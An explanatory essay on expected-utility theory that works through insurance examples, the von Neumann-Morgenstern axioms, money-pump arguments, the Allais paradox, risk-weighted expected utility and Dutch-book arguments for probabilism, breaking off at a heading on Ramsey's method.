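# What Expected-Utility Theory Requires: Consistent Preferences, with Utilities and Probabilities Left to Evidence

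## Preferences, utilities and the claim that only consistency is required

Expected-utility theory is the standard account in economics and decision theory of how a rational agent chooses when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. The agent should act as if it assigned a number to how much it wants each possible result, multiplied each number by the probability of that result, added up the products for each option, and chose the option with the highest total. The idea dates from the eighteenth century, but its modern form took shape in the 1940s and 1950s, when theorists stopped assuming the numbers and began to derive them from the agent's preferences. The agent is usually a person, but the same formulas apply to firms, animals and machines that can rank options.

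### A bicycle, two owners and a premium

Ana is deciding whether to pay €80 for a year's theft insurance on a bicycle worth €1,000. Thieves take 5 in every 100 bicycles in her town each year, and the insurer would replace hers the same day. Three results matter to her: having a bicycle and keeping the €80, having a bicycle but €80 less, and having no bicycle. In decision theory, an *outcome* is a result the agent may care about, described in whatever detail matters to the agent. Ana ranks the three outcomes in that order. A *preference* is a ranking of one option above, below or level with another.

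Going without insurance is a *lottery*, an option that yields each of several outcomes with a known probability (here 95% and 5%). Buying the policy is also a lottery, one that yields the middle outcome for certain. If Ana lived somewhere with no theft figures, going without insurance would be an *act*, an option whose outcome depends on which state of the world is actual, with no probabilities given. She would have to supply the probabilities herself, as degrees of belief. Most real decisions are closer to acts than they look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a mountaineer who has good weather statistics for the region but must still judge how far they apply to the day of the climb.

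A *utility function* is an assignment of numbers to outcomes that represents an agent's preferences. The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + … + pₙ × uₙ

Here are possible utilities for Ana and her neighbour Ben, who has the same bicycle, risk and insurance offer.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of a bicycle, no premium paid | 100 | 100 |
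| Utility of a bicycle, €80 poorer | 96 | 90 |
| Utility of no bicycle | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility without insurance | 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95 | 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95 |
| Expected utility with insurance | 96 | 90 |

Ana should insure and Ben should not. The 100 and the 0 are arbitrary end points, so the two differ only in the middle row. Ana's 96 means that she is indifferent between paying the premium and running a 4% risk of losing the bicycle. At any higher risk, she would rather pay. Ben's 90 means that he would run risks of up to 10% before paying. Perhaps Ana cycles to work and has no savings, while Ben has an old bicycle in the shed. The calculation doesn't depend on their reasons, and neither of them has made a mistake.

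People can make different choices because their beliefs differ, just as they can because their utilities differ. Suppose Ben parks beside the railway station and estimates his risk of theft at 12%. His expected utility without insurance falls to 88, below the 90 he gets with insurance, so he buys the policy even though his utilities haven't changed. Someone who sees only the purchase cannot tell whether Ben dreads losing the bicycle or thinks a theft is likely.

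### Bernoulli's curve, and the modern reversal

Theft costs the owner of a bicycle like Ana's an average of €50 a year, so under a rule of maximising expected money, every owner should refuse a policy at €80. Mathematicians of the early eighteenth century used that rule. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli (1954) rejected it in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, first published in Latin in 1738, because it gives everyone the same answer. He imagined a very poor man with a ticket that is equally likely to pay 20,000 ducats or nothing, and so is worth 10,000 ducats on average. Bernoulli thought the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price.

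His replacement was a particular utility function. He supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has, so a gain of dx on wealth x adds b·dx/x, for some constant b. Summing these gains from a starting wealth a gives a utility of b·log(x/a), which means that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility.

Bernoulli put the function to work on insurance. Caius, a merchant in Petersburg, expects a cargo worth 10,000 rubles by sea. Five ships in a hundred go down on the route, and the premium is 800 rubles. If x is the rest of his fortune, his expected utility is

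- 0.95 × log(x + 10,000) + 0.05 × log(x) without insurance, and
- log(x + 9,200) with it.

The two are equal when x is about 5,043 rubles. Below that Caius should insure, and above it he should not.

Ana's bicycle case is the cargo case at a tenth of the scale, so on Bernoulli's function she should insure only if her other wealth is below about €504. Bernoulli counted the capacity to earn as part of a person's wealth, so a beggar who takes in ten ducats a year might own the equivalent of a hundred. Almost anyone with a job therefore has more than €504, and by that standard Ana, with her 96, is wrong to buy the insurance.

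Bernoulli allowed exceptions to logarithmic utility. He conceded that a rich prisoner who needs 2,000 more ducats to buy his freedom may value that sum more than a poorer man does, but he set such cases aside as rare. His most famous evidence, the St Petersburg game, can also be explained without the logarithm. In the game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize starts at one ducat and doubles with each further toss. The average payment is infinite, yet any sensible person would gladly sell the chance for twenty ducats. With logarithmic utility, the game is worth about three ducats to a man who owns ten and about six to a man who owns a thousand. But Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician in Geneva, had already reached a price just under three ducats by taking utility to be the square root of the sum won.

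The modern theory runs in the opposite direction. It starts from the agent's preferences, whatever they are, and derives a utility function that fits them. Mongin (1997), in *Expected Utility Theory*, credits Bernoulli with the first systematic use of expected utility and dates the derivation in its present form to the early 1950s, when Jacob Marschak, and then Israel Herstein and John Milnor, built on the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Their result is a *representation theorem*, a proof that preferences satisfy certain conditions, the axioms, exactly when some utility function represents them. *Consistency*, in what follows, means satisfying those axioms together. (The axioms themselves need a section of their own.)

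Modern expected-utility theory allows a rational person to gamble on a fair game, which Bernoulli held was always irrational. By his reckoning, a player with 100 ducats who bets 50 of them on an even chance exchanges 100 ducats for a prospect worth less than 87. But suppose a player's utility is the square of her wealth. Keeping her 100 ducats gives her a utility of 100² = 10,000, while betting gives her an expected utility of ½ × 50² + ½ × 150² = 12,500. She should bet, and the modern theory does not count her preferences as irrational. In that theory, Bernoulli's logarithm is one hypothesis about some people's utilities.

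The reversal also changes what "utility" means. Utility only indicates where an option stands in a preference ranking, so Ana does not prefer the policy *because* it has more utility, as if utility were a kind of pleasure that policies contain. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on how economists model choice, treats that reading as a mistake. Someone who gives all her money away can maximise expected utility just as well as a miser can.

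### What the numbers measure

If only the order of the outcomes mattered, any numbers in the right order would do. Such numbers form an *ordinal* scale, like finishing places in a race. Ana and Ben rank the three outcomes in the same order but choose differently between lotteries, so an ordinal scale is too weak to represent such choices.

Expected utility needs an *interval* scale, on which the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful but the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Temperature is usually measured on such a scale. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, changes no fact about the weather. But 20°C is not "twice as hot" as 10°C, since the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F. Similarly, multiplying all of Ana's utilities by 5 and adding 20 gives 520, 500 and 20. Her expected utility is now 495 without insurance and 500 with it, so she still insures.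 The gap between no bicycle and the middle outcome is still 24 times the gap between the middle outcome and the best one. Any positive multiplier and any added constant would preserve her decision and this ratio. Replacing her original 96 for the middle outcome with Ben's 90 would reverse her decision, even though the outcomes would stay in the same order.

Because each person's zero and unit are arbitrary, two people's utility numbers cannot be compared. Losing the bicycle has utility 0 for both Ana and Ben, but it could ruin one of them and only mildly annoy the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people could even rank every option the same way, lotteries included, while one finds some outcomes excellent and others sheer torture and the other finds nothing very good or very bad.

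Scholars dispute whether the gaps measure how *strongly* a person prefers one thing to another. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* takes expected utilities to indicate the intensity of preferences as well as their order. Mongin reports that the long "measurability controversy" of the 1950s mostly went against this view, although the economist John Harsanyi continued to defend it. Mongin's side seems to have the stronger case. Ana's 96 summarises which risks she will take. She might have reached that number because losing the bicycle would be dreadful for her or because she dislikes taking chances, and her choices between lotteries yield the same number either way. Treating it as a measure of intensity therefore requires a further assumption.

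### Two claims, and a third that often travels with them

Much of the argument about expected-utility theory concerns two claims. The normative claim is that rationality requires an agent's preferences to be consistent and its degrees of belief to be *coherent* (to obey the laws of probability), and requires nothing more of what the agent wants or believes. The empirical claim is that an agent's particular utilities and probabilities are matters of fact that we have to discover.

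*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates the normative claim with Peter, who would rather have a side serving of mouse droppings than of carrots. This preference alone is not open to criticism, and Peter is irrational only if he also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy. The same applies to beliefs. An owner who puts the risk of theft at 60% without evidence is coherent as long as she puts the chance of no theft at 40%, and the formal theory does not cover how she arrived at the 60%.

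Silence is weaker than permission, though, and the words "nothing more" in the normative claim are an addition to the theory. A person can accept every requirement of consistency and still think that rationality demands more. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, imagined someone indifferent to anything that happens to him on a future Tuesday, and many people find that attitude irrational however well it fits with the rest of his preferences. For those who think so, as Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, points out, expected-utility theory is at best an incomplete account of practical rationality. (Some limit on what may be desired may be needed even to give consistency any force, depending on how finely one may describe outcomes.)

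The empirical claim follows from how much consistency leaves open. If we know only that Ana is consistent and how she ranks the outcomes, her utility for the middle one could be anywhere between 0 and 100. If she then buys the policy, believing the risk to be 5%, that utility must be at least 95. We learn this from her choice together with a premise about her beliefs. Without such a premise, choices can badly mislead us about preferences. Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is already dead, so his choice doesn't show that he preferred death to eloping with her, even though he could have done so.

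People often assume a third claim along with these two, that real agents are at least roughly consistent. This is a claim about behaviour, and neither of the others implies it. Different uses of the theory depend on different claims.

Advice and criticism depend on the normative claim. An adviser might work through Ana's table with her before she decides, or a critic might judge afterwards whether she chose well. Thoma distinguishes these two uses because, if people calculate badly and do better with simple rules of thumb, the theory could be the right standard for judging choices but a poor method for making them.

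Predicting or explaining what people do requires the claim about behaviour, plus facts about what they want and believe. An insurer needs them to predict how many policies will sell at €80. An economist needs them to explain why shares in private prisons jumped when Donald Trump beat Hillary Clinton, who had proposed shutting those prisons down. The explanation combines investors' preference for higher returns with their beliefs about how the election would affect the companies.

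People's preferences are not always consistent. In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais asked people two questions about lotteries, and most gave answers that no utility function can fit. This does not by itself refute the claim that people should be consistent, any more than wrong sums refute arithmetic. But Allais argued that people could have good reasons for those answers, and if he was right, the theory's standard of consistency is flawed.

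An inconsistent agent also raises a difficulty for the empirical claim, because she may have no utilities to discover. On the view Thoma calls constructivist, utilities are only a convenient way to represent preferences that satisfy the axioms, so a person who violates the axioms has no utility function. On the realist view, utilities measure something psychological, such as strength of desire, which a person has whether or not her choices are consistent. A realist can say that Ana strongly wants her bicycle but failed to act on that desire, while a constructivist can't assign her utilities until her preferences satisfy the axioms.

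## How four axioms turn choices between lotteries into a utility function

Ana's 96 means that she is indifferent between paying the premium and running a 4% risk of losing her bicycle. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern based a general method on such comparisons. If an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms, one such indifference for each outcome determines how the agent ranks every lottery over those outcomes.

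### The axioms and the theorem

X ≽ Y means that the agent finds lottery X at least as good as lottery Y. She prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) if X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. She is indifferent between them (X ~ Y) if both hold.

Lotteries can have other lotteries as prizes. The *mixture* pX + (1 − p)Z gives a chance p of playing X and a chance 1 − p of playing Z. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, mixes a lottery that yields three prizes with chances 0.7, 0.3 and 0 with another that yields the same prizes with chances 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If p is 0.6, the chance of the first prize is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the chances of the other two are 0.3 and 0.2.

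The axioms apply to all lotteries X, Y and Z.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X | The agent can rank any two lotteries, if only as level |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | Rankings carry along a chain |
| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z | A small enough chance of the worst does not spoil the best, and a small enough chance of the best does not redeem the worst |
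| Independence | If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z whenever 0 < p ≤ 1, and likewise for ~ | Mixing the same third lottery into both options leaves their ranking alone |

Oddly, independence, which has caused most of the arguments since, is not explicit in von Neumann and Morgenstern's own account, as Mongin points out.

For lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that X ≽ Y if and only if the expected utility of X is at least that of Y. The function is unique *up to a positive affine transformation*, which means every other function that works has the form au + b, where a > 0. Li proved both parts of this theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step. Nobody disputes the mathematics, so the arguments are about whether a rational agent has to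 satisfy the axioms.

### The proof as a recipe

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the measurement with three holiday destinations. Suppose Carla prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and can have one of two raffle tickets.

| | Cardiff | Bangkok | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ticket | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Blue ticket | 10% | 80% | 10% |

Her ranking of the holidays doesn't tell us which ticket she will take. The proof of the theorem shows how to find out.

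1. Pick a best and a worst outcome. Completeness and transitivity guarantee that a finite set has them, and *Measure of Morality* (2025) begins its proof here. Give Cardiff utility 1 and Amsterdam utility 0. (If Carla were indifferent between all three, we could give them all the same utility and stop.)
2. Show that a larger chance of the best is better. Compare a 70% chance of Cardiff with a 60% chance, with Amsterdam otherwise. The two lotteries can share a 60% chance of Cardiff and a 30% chance of Amsterdam. In the remaining 10%, the first yields Cardiff and the second Amsterdam. Carla prefers Cardiff, so by independence she prefers the first lottery. (Some textbooks, such as *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015), make this step an axiom of its own.)
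3. Calibrate the outcomes in between. Offer Carla a choice between Bangkok for certain and a chance p of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. She takes the lottery when p is close to 1 and Bangkok when p is close to 0. By step 2 she switches only once, and by continuity there is a value of p at which she is indifferent. Suppose it is 0.75. That is her utility for Bangkok.
4. Substitute. By independence, we can replace Bangkok on each ticket with the lottery that Carla finds level with it. Each ticket now yields only Cardiff or Amsterdam. The total chance of Cardiff is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.725 on the red ticket and 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.7 on the blue one.
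5. Compare the totals. By step 2, Carla prefers the red ticket.

The total chance of Cardiff in step 4 is the ticket's expected utility. This formula follows from Carla's preferences, so we don't have to assume that she multiplies and adds. If her point of indifference for Bangkok had been above 0.8, the same steps would have shown that she prefers the blue ticket.

Step 4 assumes that Carla treats a raffle whose prize is another raffle as equivalent to a single raffle with the same overall chances. This assumption is easy to miss because the usual notation for lotteries builds it in, but Mongin notes that it is a real claim about behaviour, and that researchers now blame it for some of people's violations of expected-utility theory.

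Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms, because any two numbers can be compared, "at least as large as" is transitive, and the expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts.

### What the axioms fix and what they let through

The 0 and 1 in step 1 were arbitrary, like the end points of Ana's scale. If we multiply every utility by a positive number a and add b, each lottery's expected utility EU becomes a × EU + b, with b added in full because the probabilities sum to 1. Since a is positive, this doesn't change which of two lotteries has the higher expected utility.

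Changing u in any other way would stop it from representing Carla's preferences. Any function v that represents them must give Bangkok the same value as the lottery she considers equally good, so v(Bangkok) = 0.75 × v(Cardiff) + 0.25 × v(Amsterdam). Therefore v = au + b, where a is v(Cardiff) − v(Amsterdam) and b is v(Amsterdam).

The axioms place no limit on what the agent likes. Max prefers €0 to €50 and €50 to €100, and he ranks lotteries by their expected utility, with u(m) = −m. His preferences are unusual, but they satisfy all four axioms. Nina prefers €100 to €50 and €50 to €0, as most people do, but she also prefers €0 to €100. A utility function for her would need u(100) > u(50) > u(0) > u(100), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself, so she has no utility function.

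### Transitivity and the money pump

People with preferences like Nina's will pay to end up where they started. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time she gets more prestige for only slightly less money. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. For a $20 bribe, the dean swaps her A for C. For another $20 he swaps C for B, and for a third $20 he swaps B for A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the swaps.

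An academic who knew the dean's plan would stop at C. She can foresee that accepting the second offer would leave her with A minus the bribes, because she would then pay to exchange B for A, and she prefers C to that. Gustafsson therefore puts the payment first. The dean announces three offers, each made only if she refuses the one before: pay $20 to keep A with no further offers, swap A for B, and swap A for C. Reasoning backwards, she would accept C at the last offer. At the second, she would take B because she prefers it to C. Her choice at the first is therefore between B and A minus $20. If she prefers A to B by more than $20, she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

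Transitivity also forbids patterns milder than cycles. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and is indifferent within each pair. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. We can still build a cycle from her preferences by rolling a die to decide how much sugar she gets.

| | Die shows 1–2 | Die shows 3–4 | Die shows 5–6 |
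|---|---|---|---|
| First cup | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Second cup | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |
| Third cup | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |

The first cup is as good as the second on four faces of the die and better on the other two, so she should prefer it. By the same reasoning she should prefer the second to the third and the third to the first, so the dean can now exploit her too.

The most serious objection to transitivity is that different considerations may matter in different comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example, in connection with the philosopher Larry Temkin, of a buyer comparing three cars. Speed may stand out between cars A and B, safety between B and C, and beauty between A and C. The objection is that preferences formed on such different grounds need not be transitive. The philosopher John Broome replies that how desirable a fully described car is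 cannot depend on which car it is compared with. If the comparison changes something that matters to the buyer, the car's description should include it. Broome's reply assumes that preferences are judgments about which option is better, and Temkin could dispute that. But if the buyer's preferences form a cycle, she still loses money by accepting the dean's offers, whatever her reasons.

### Completeness and options that resist comparison

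Someone might decline to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, and it isn't obvious that she is irrational. If "preference" meant only "what she would choose", completeness would hold automatically, since she has to choose something. But we couldn't tell from her choice whether she considers the options equally good or cannot compare them.

A small improvement to one option can distinguish indifference from incomplete preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and one's long-lost wedding album. If a collector were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make him prefer the egg. If he still has no preference after the dollar is added, he has what Gustafsson calls a *preferential gap*, and his preferences are incomplete.

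Utility functions can represent preferences even without completeness. Suppose Carla knows only that Bangkok is better than a 70% chance of Cardiff and worse than an 85% chance. We can represent her preferences with a set of utility functions, one for each value of Bangkok in that range. Some of them rank the red ticket higher and some the blue, so she prefers neither, but all of them rank a 90% chance of Cardiff above Bangkok. More generally, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) notes that a strong form of independence is enough to represent even an incomplete ranking by expected values, if the values may be vectors instead of single numbers.

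A preferential gap might leave its owner worse off. Suppose the collector owns the egg. He can keep it for free, or move on to a choice between taking the album and paying $1 to keep the egg. Since he has no preference between the album and the egg, even when keeping the egg costs $1, nothing stops him from moving on and then paying the fee. That would be a *dominated* choice, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in a respect he cares about and better in none.

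Thornley argues that the collector can avoid this by never choosing an option he likes less than one he has already turned down. After giving up the egg, he therefore takes the album. If he can foresee the offers, this rule never makes him act against a preference. Suppose he had turned down A, which he prefers to B, so the rule excluded B and left him with C, which he likes less than B. He would then also like C less than A, so he would have had no reason to turn down A.

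Gustafsson has a longer pump, meant to catch even cautious people. The collector now faces up to four choices in turn:

1. Take the egg minus $1, or go on.
2. Take the egg minus $2, or go on.
3. Take the album, or go on.
4. Take the egg, or take the album minus $1.

At the fourth choice he might take either option. So at the third, going on risks leaving him with the album minus $1 and offers nothing he prefers to the album. Being cautious, he takes the album. The second choice is then between the album and the egg minus $2, and he could take either. At the first, going on risks leaving him with the egg minus $2 and offers nothing he prefers to the egg minus $1, so he takes the egg minus $1, even though he could have had the egg for free.

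A collector who follows Thornley's rule also escapes this pump. By the fourth choice he has turned down the album, so he won't accept the album minus $1 and can now safely continue.

Gustafsson rejects rules of this type. At the fourth choice the album is no longer available, so he asks why it should still count against the album minus $1. To him that is like honouring a sunk cost. His argument assumes that only options the agent can still reach affect what it is rational to choose.

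Thornley mainly disputes a claim often made by writers on AI safety, that theorems show any agent who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to make dominated choices. He argues that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result doesn't involve exploitation, and money-pump arguments need further premises. For his purposes, it is enough that an advanced artificial agent *might* remember what it has turned down and act on that memory, whether or not Gustafsson would call this rational.

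Gustafsson replies that avoiding pumps can't be the only reason for the rule, since an agent could also avoid them by completing its preferences. That is true, but it doesn't show that an agent with incomplete preferences must lose out, which was the point at issue. A stronger reply is that an agent who follows the rule may come to look like one with complete preferences. Once the collector has chosen the album over the egg, for example, he acts as if he preferred the album to the egg minus $1. Thornley accepts this, but only for an agent who has already turned down a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

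Thornley seems right that incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated choices. This also matters for Gustafsson's arguments for continuity and for the full versions of transitivity and independence, which all assume completeness, though his money-pump argument against preference cycles does not.

### Continuity and small risks of death

Many people say they would not accept any risk of death, however small, for $10. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia observes that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. If the crossing carries a one-in-ten-million risk of death, then for someone who crosses, the loss of her life is less than ten million times as large, on her utility scale, as the gain of $10. Continuity requires only that this ratio be finite.

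A defender of absolute priorities can answer that people cross streets thoughtlessly, or that they shouldn't. Such defenders have a worked-out alternative, *lexicographic* utility theory, which ranks options first by how well they avoid the catastrophe and considers anything else only to break ties. The philosophers Paul Bartha and C. Tyler DesRoches have defended it as a way to make the precautionary principle exact. But almost everything we do carries some chance of disaster, so a strict lexicographic agent would let the smallest difference in that chance settle nearly every decision, and the $10 would almost never count.

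Gustafsson describes his argument for continuity as only almost a money pump. It concerns someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death for the second bar. If she holds a lottery that will almost certainly yield two bars but otherwise kills her, she will pay the same sum to remove the risk whether it is one in a million or one in a trillion. That looks excessive, but unlike the academic with her three contracts, she gets something for her money. Gustafsson concedes that the principle she violates may be less plausible than the one against paying for what you could keep for free.

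### Independence and the Allais choices

The case for independence is easiest to see when the lottery takes place in stages. Suppose a coin toss decides whether you receive Z or get to choose between X and Y. If you receive Z, your preference between X and Y makes no difference. If you don't, Z is no longer possible, and you should choose whichever of X and Y you prefer. So it seems that Z should not affect the choice.

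Allais's questions challenge this reasoning. His original prizes ran to hundreds of millions of francs, but the Stanford Encyclopedia gives a version with smaller prizes, in which someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, risky | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| First choice, safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Second choice, risky | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
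| Second choice, safer | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. In the first, a slightly bigger prize doesn't seem worth giving up a certain $2,400. In the second, they will probably win nothing whichever option they take, so a slightly higher chance of losing hardly matters to them.

No utility function fits both answers. Preferring the safe option in the first choice requires

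u(2,400) > 0.01 × u(0) + 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.66 × u(2,400),

and subtracting 0.66 × u(2,400) from both sides leaves

0.34 × u(2,400) > 0.01 × u(0) + 0.33 × u(2,500).

Preferring the risky option in the second choice requires

0.67 × u(0) + 0.33 × u(2,500) > 0.34 × u(2,400) + 0.66 × u(0),

and subtracting 0.66 × u(0) from both sides leaves the opposite inequality. Tickets 35–100 pay the same whichever option you take, so by independence they shouldn't affect either choice. Without them, the two choices are identical.

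Gustafsson's pump for these preferences uses a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, Alma will hold the safer option from the second choice. If it lands tails, she will hold the risky option from the first. Either way she will hold the option she likes less, and a dealer will then offer to swap it for the other option from the same choice for $2. She knows she would accept. But over the whole procedure, she has a 16.5% chance of $2,500, a 50% chance of $2,400 and a 33.5% chance of nothing whether or not she would swap, so swapping only loses her $2. If the dealer offers beforehand to stay away for $1, she therefore accepts, and pays for a gamble she could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

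Alma could escape as the collector did, by remembering her earlier options and sticking to a plan. But after the toss she would have to refuse a swap that she wants at that moment, whereas the collector never had to act against a preference. The pump for independence is therefore harder to dismiss than the pump for completeness, and it doesn't rely on completeness either.

A review of Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists three responses to the Allais paradox: reject expected-utility theory, call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the outcomes so that the conflict disappears. Buchak takes the first and Gustafsson the second. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak (2012) objects that expected-utility theory does not let people care about "global" properties of a gamble, such as its worst possible outcome. Two people could have the same desires and beliefs,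 yet differ in how willing they are to risk a bad result for the chance of a good one.

Her theory, *risk-weighted expected utility*, adds a risk function r, which converts probabilities into weights between 0 and 1. As Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, explains, the weight of an outcome depends on its own probability and also on the probability of getting something strictly better. For a gamble with three outcomes, start from the utility of the worst and add each possible improvement, weighted by r of the chance of getting at least that far:

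value = u(worst) + r(chance of at least the middle) × [u(middle) − u(worst)] + r(chance of the best) × [u(best) − u(middle)]

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) gives √p as the risk function of someone who seeks risk. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which shrinks the weight of improvements she isn't sure to get. Suppose her utilities for $0, $2,400 and $2,500 are 0, 10 and 11.

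| | Value with r(p) = p | Value with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| First choice, risky | 0.99 × 10 + 0.33 × 1 = 10.23 | 0.9801 × 10 + 0.1089 × 1 = 9.91 |
| First choice, safe | 10 | 10 |
| Second choice, risky | 0.33 × 11 = 3.63 | 0.1089 × 11 = 1.20 |
| Second choice, safer | 0.34 × 10 = 3.40 | 0.1156 × 10 = 1.16 |

With ordinary expected utility she takes the risky option both times. With the squared weights she makes the Allais choices.

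Buchak's theory is one of several that economists call rank-dependent, because they put outcomes in order before weighting them. Mongin explains that an earlier formula by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distorted each probability separately, so it could favour a plainly worse lottery, with probability moved from better prizes to poorer ones. Weighting the probability of doing *at least* as well as a given outcome avoids this problem.

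Alma's preferences fit Buchak's theory, so the dealer can exploit someone who follows it unless she sticks to plans she would rather abandon. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) answers critics on the Allais preferences and on Dutch books, which are sets of bets that together guarantee a loss. Someone who follows the theory may also be averse to tossing a coin between two options she likes equally. With r(p) = p², an even chance of 10 units of utility or nothing is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, the same as 2.5 units for certain. But a coin toss between that gamble and the sure 2.5 is worth only 0.75² × 2.5 + 0.25² × 7.5, or about 1.9. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Luke Williamson (2024) defend a rival theory that drops independence without this effect.

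Dropping independence changes what we can infer about utility from a choice, whichever rival theory one prefers. Carla was indifferent between Bangkok and a 75% chance of Cardiff, so in expected-utility theory her utility for Bangkok is 0.75. If she is a cautious agent of Buchak's kind with r(p) = p², her utility for Bangkok is 0.75², or about 0.56, and the difference of 0.19 reflects her attitude to risk. We cannot tell from this one indifference which description of her is right.

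## How preferences fix probabilities, and how far they fix both functions

Carla's raffle tickets had their chances printed on them. When an agent has only her own degrees of belief to go on, expected-utility theorists need to explain why these should obey the laws of probability, and how an observer could infer them from her preferences alone.

### Prices for tickets on rain

Suppose a ticket pays €1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. On the *betting interpretation*, as the textbook chapter *Probabilism* explains it, a person's degree of belief in rain is the most she would pay for the ticket, as a fraction of €1. Offering her bets is a way to measure her degree of belief, as using a balance scale is a way to measure an object's mass.

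Suppose Vera would pay €0.60 for this ticket and €0.50 for another that pays €1 if it doesn't rain. A bookmaker sells her both for €1.10. Exactly one of them will pay, so she gets €1 back and loses €0.10 whatever the weather. Her two purchases together form a Dutch book. Prices that add up to too little are no safer. If Vera valued the tickets at €0.60 and €0.30, the bookmaker would buy both from her for €0.90 and then collect €1. (This second book works only if she will sell a ticket for the price at which she would buy it.)

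In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published a theorem about such prices. For any finite list of events, an agent is safe from a Dutch book if and only if some probability function fits all her prices. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) uses the theorem to measure incoherence by the largest profit a bookmaker can guarantee per euro of total stakes, so a coherent agent scores zero. Vera scores €0.05, because the bookmaker makes €0.10 on two €1 tickets.

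Half of the theorem, that coherent prices allow no Dutch book, has a short proof. If Vera's prices fit a probability function, then under that function each ticket's average payout equals its price, and the same is true of any package of tickets. A package that lost money in every possible case would lose money on average, so no such package exists. The other half is that every incoherent set of prices allows a Dutch book. For example, suppose Vera prices a ticket on rain at €0.20, one on snow at €0.30 and one on "rain or snow" at €0.60, and that it can't both rain and snow. The bookmaker sells her the third ticket and buys the first two from her for €0.50 in total. The payouts cancel whatever the weather, and he keeps €0.10.

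Vera can become coherent by cutting her price for rain to €0.50 or her price for no rain to €0.40. She could also choose €0.01 and €0.99. The theorem gives no reason to choose one of these pairs over another, or to choose one coherent *prior*, the degrees of belief an agent starts from before evidence arrives, over another. Andrews warns that a coherent agent's prior and utility function could both be terrible.

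Some philosophers add further rules that standard expected-utility theory does not include. David Lewis proposed in 1980 that someone who knows the chance of an event, and has no better information, should believe in it to that degree. A cyclist in Ana's town who knows that her risk of theft is 5%, but believes in a theft to degree 0.6, can be coherent and still break Lewis's rule. An older rule, the principle of indifference, is to treat symmetrical cases as equally likely when no evidence favours any of them. It works well for dice, but people can disagree about which cases are symmetrical. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If we treat all lengths as equally likely, the probability that a cube's side is at most 1 cm is 1/2, but if we treat all volumes from 0 to 8 cm³ as equally likely, it is 1/8.

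Ticket prices are also a flawed measure of belief, because they depend on how much the agent wants money. Suppose a man has 1,000 ducats and Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, and thinks rain as likely as not. He would pay at most about 382 ducats for a ticket that pays 1,000 if it rains, and the same for a ticket on no rain. If we read his beliefs off these prices, his probabilities for rain and no rain add up to only 0.76, although he is coherent. Smaller stakes reduce the distortion, but to correct for it we would have to know his utilities. The previous section's method for measuring utilities used lotteries with known probabilities, which we don't have here.

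### Ramsey's way of measuring both at once

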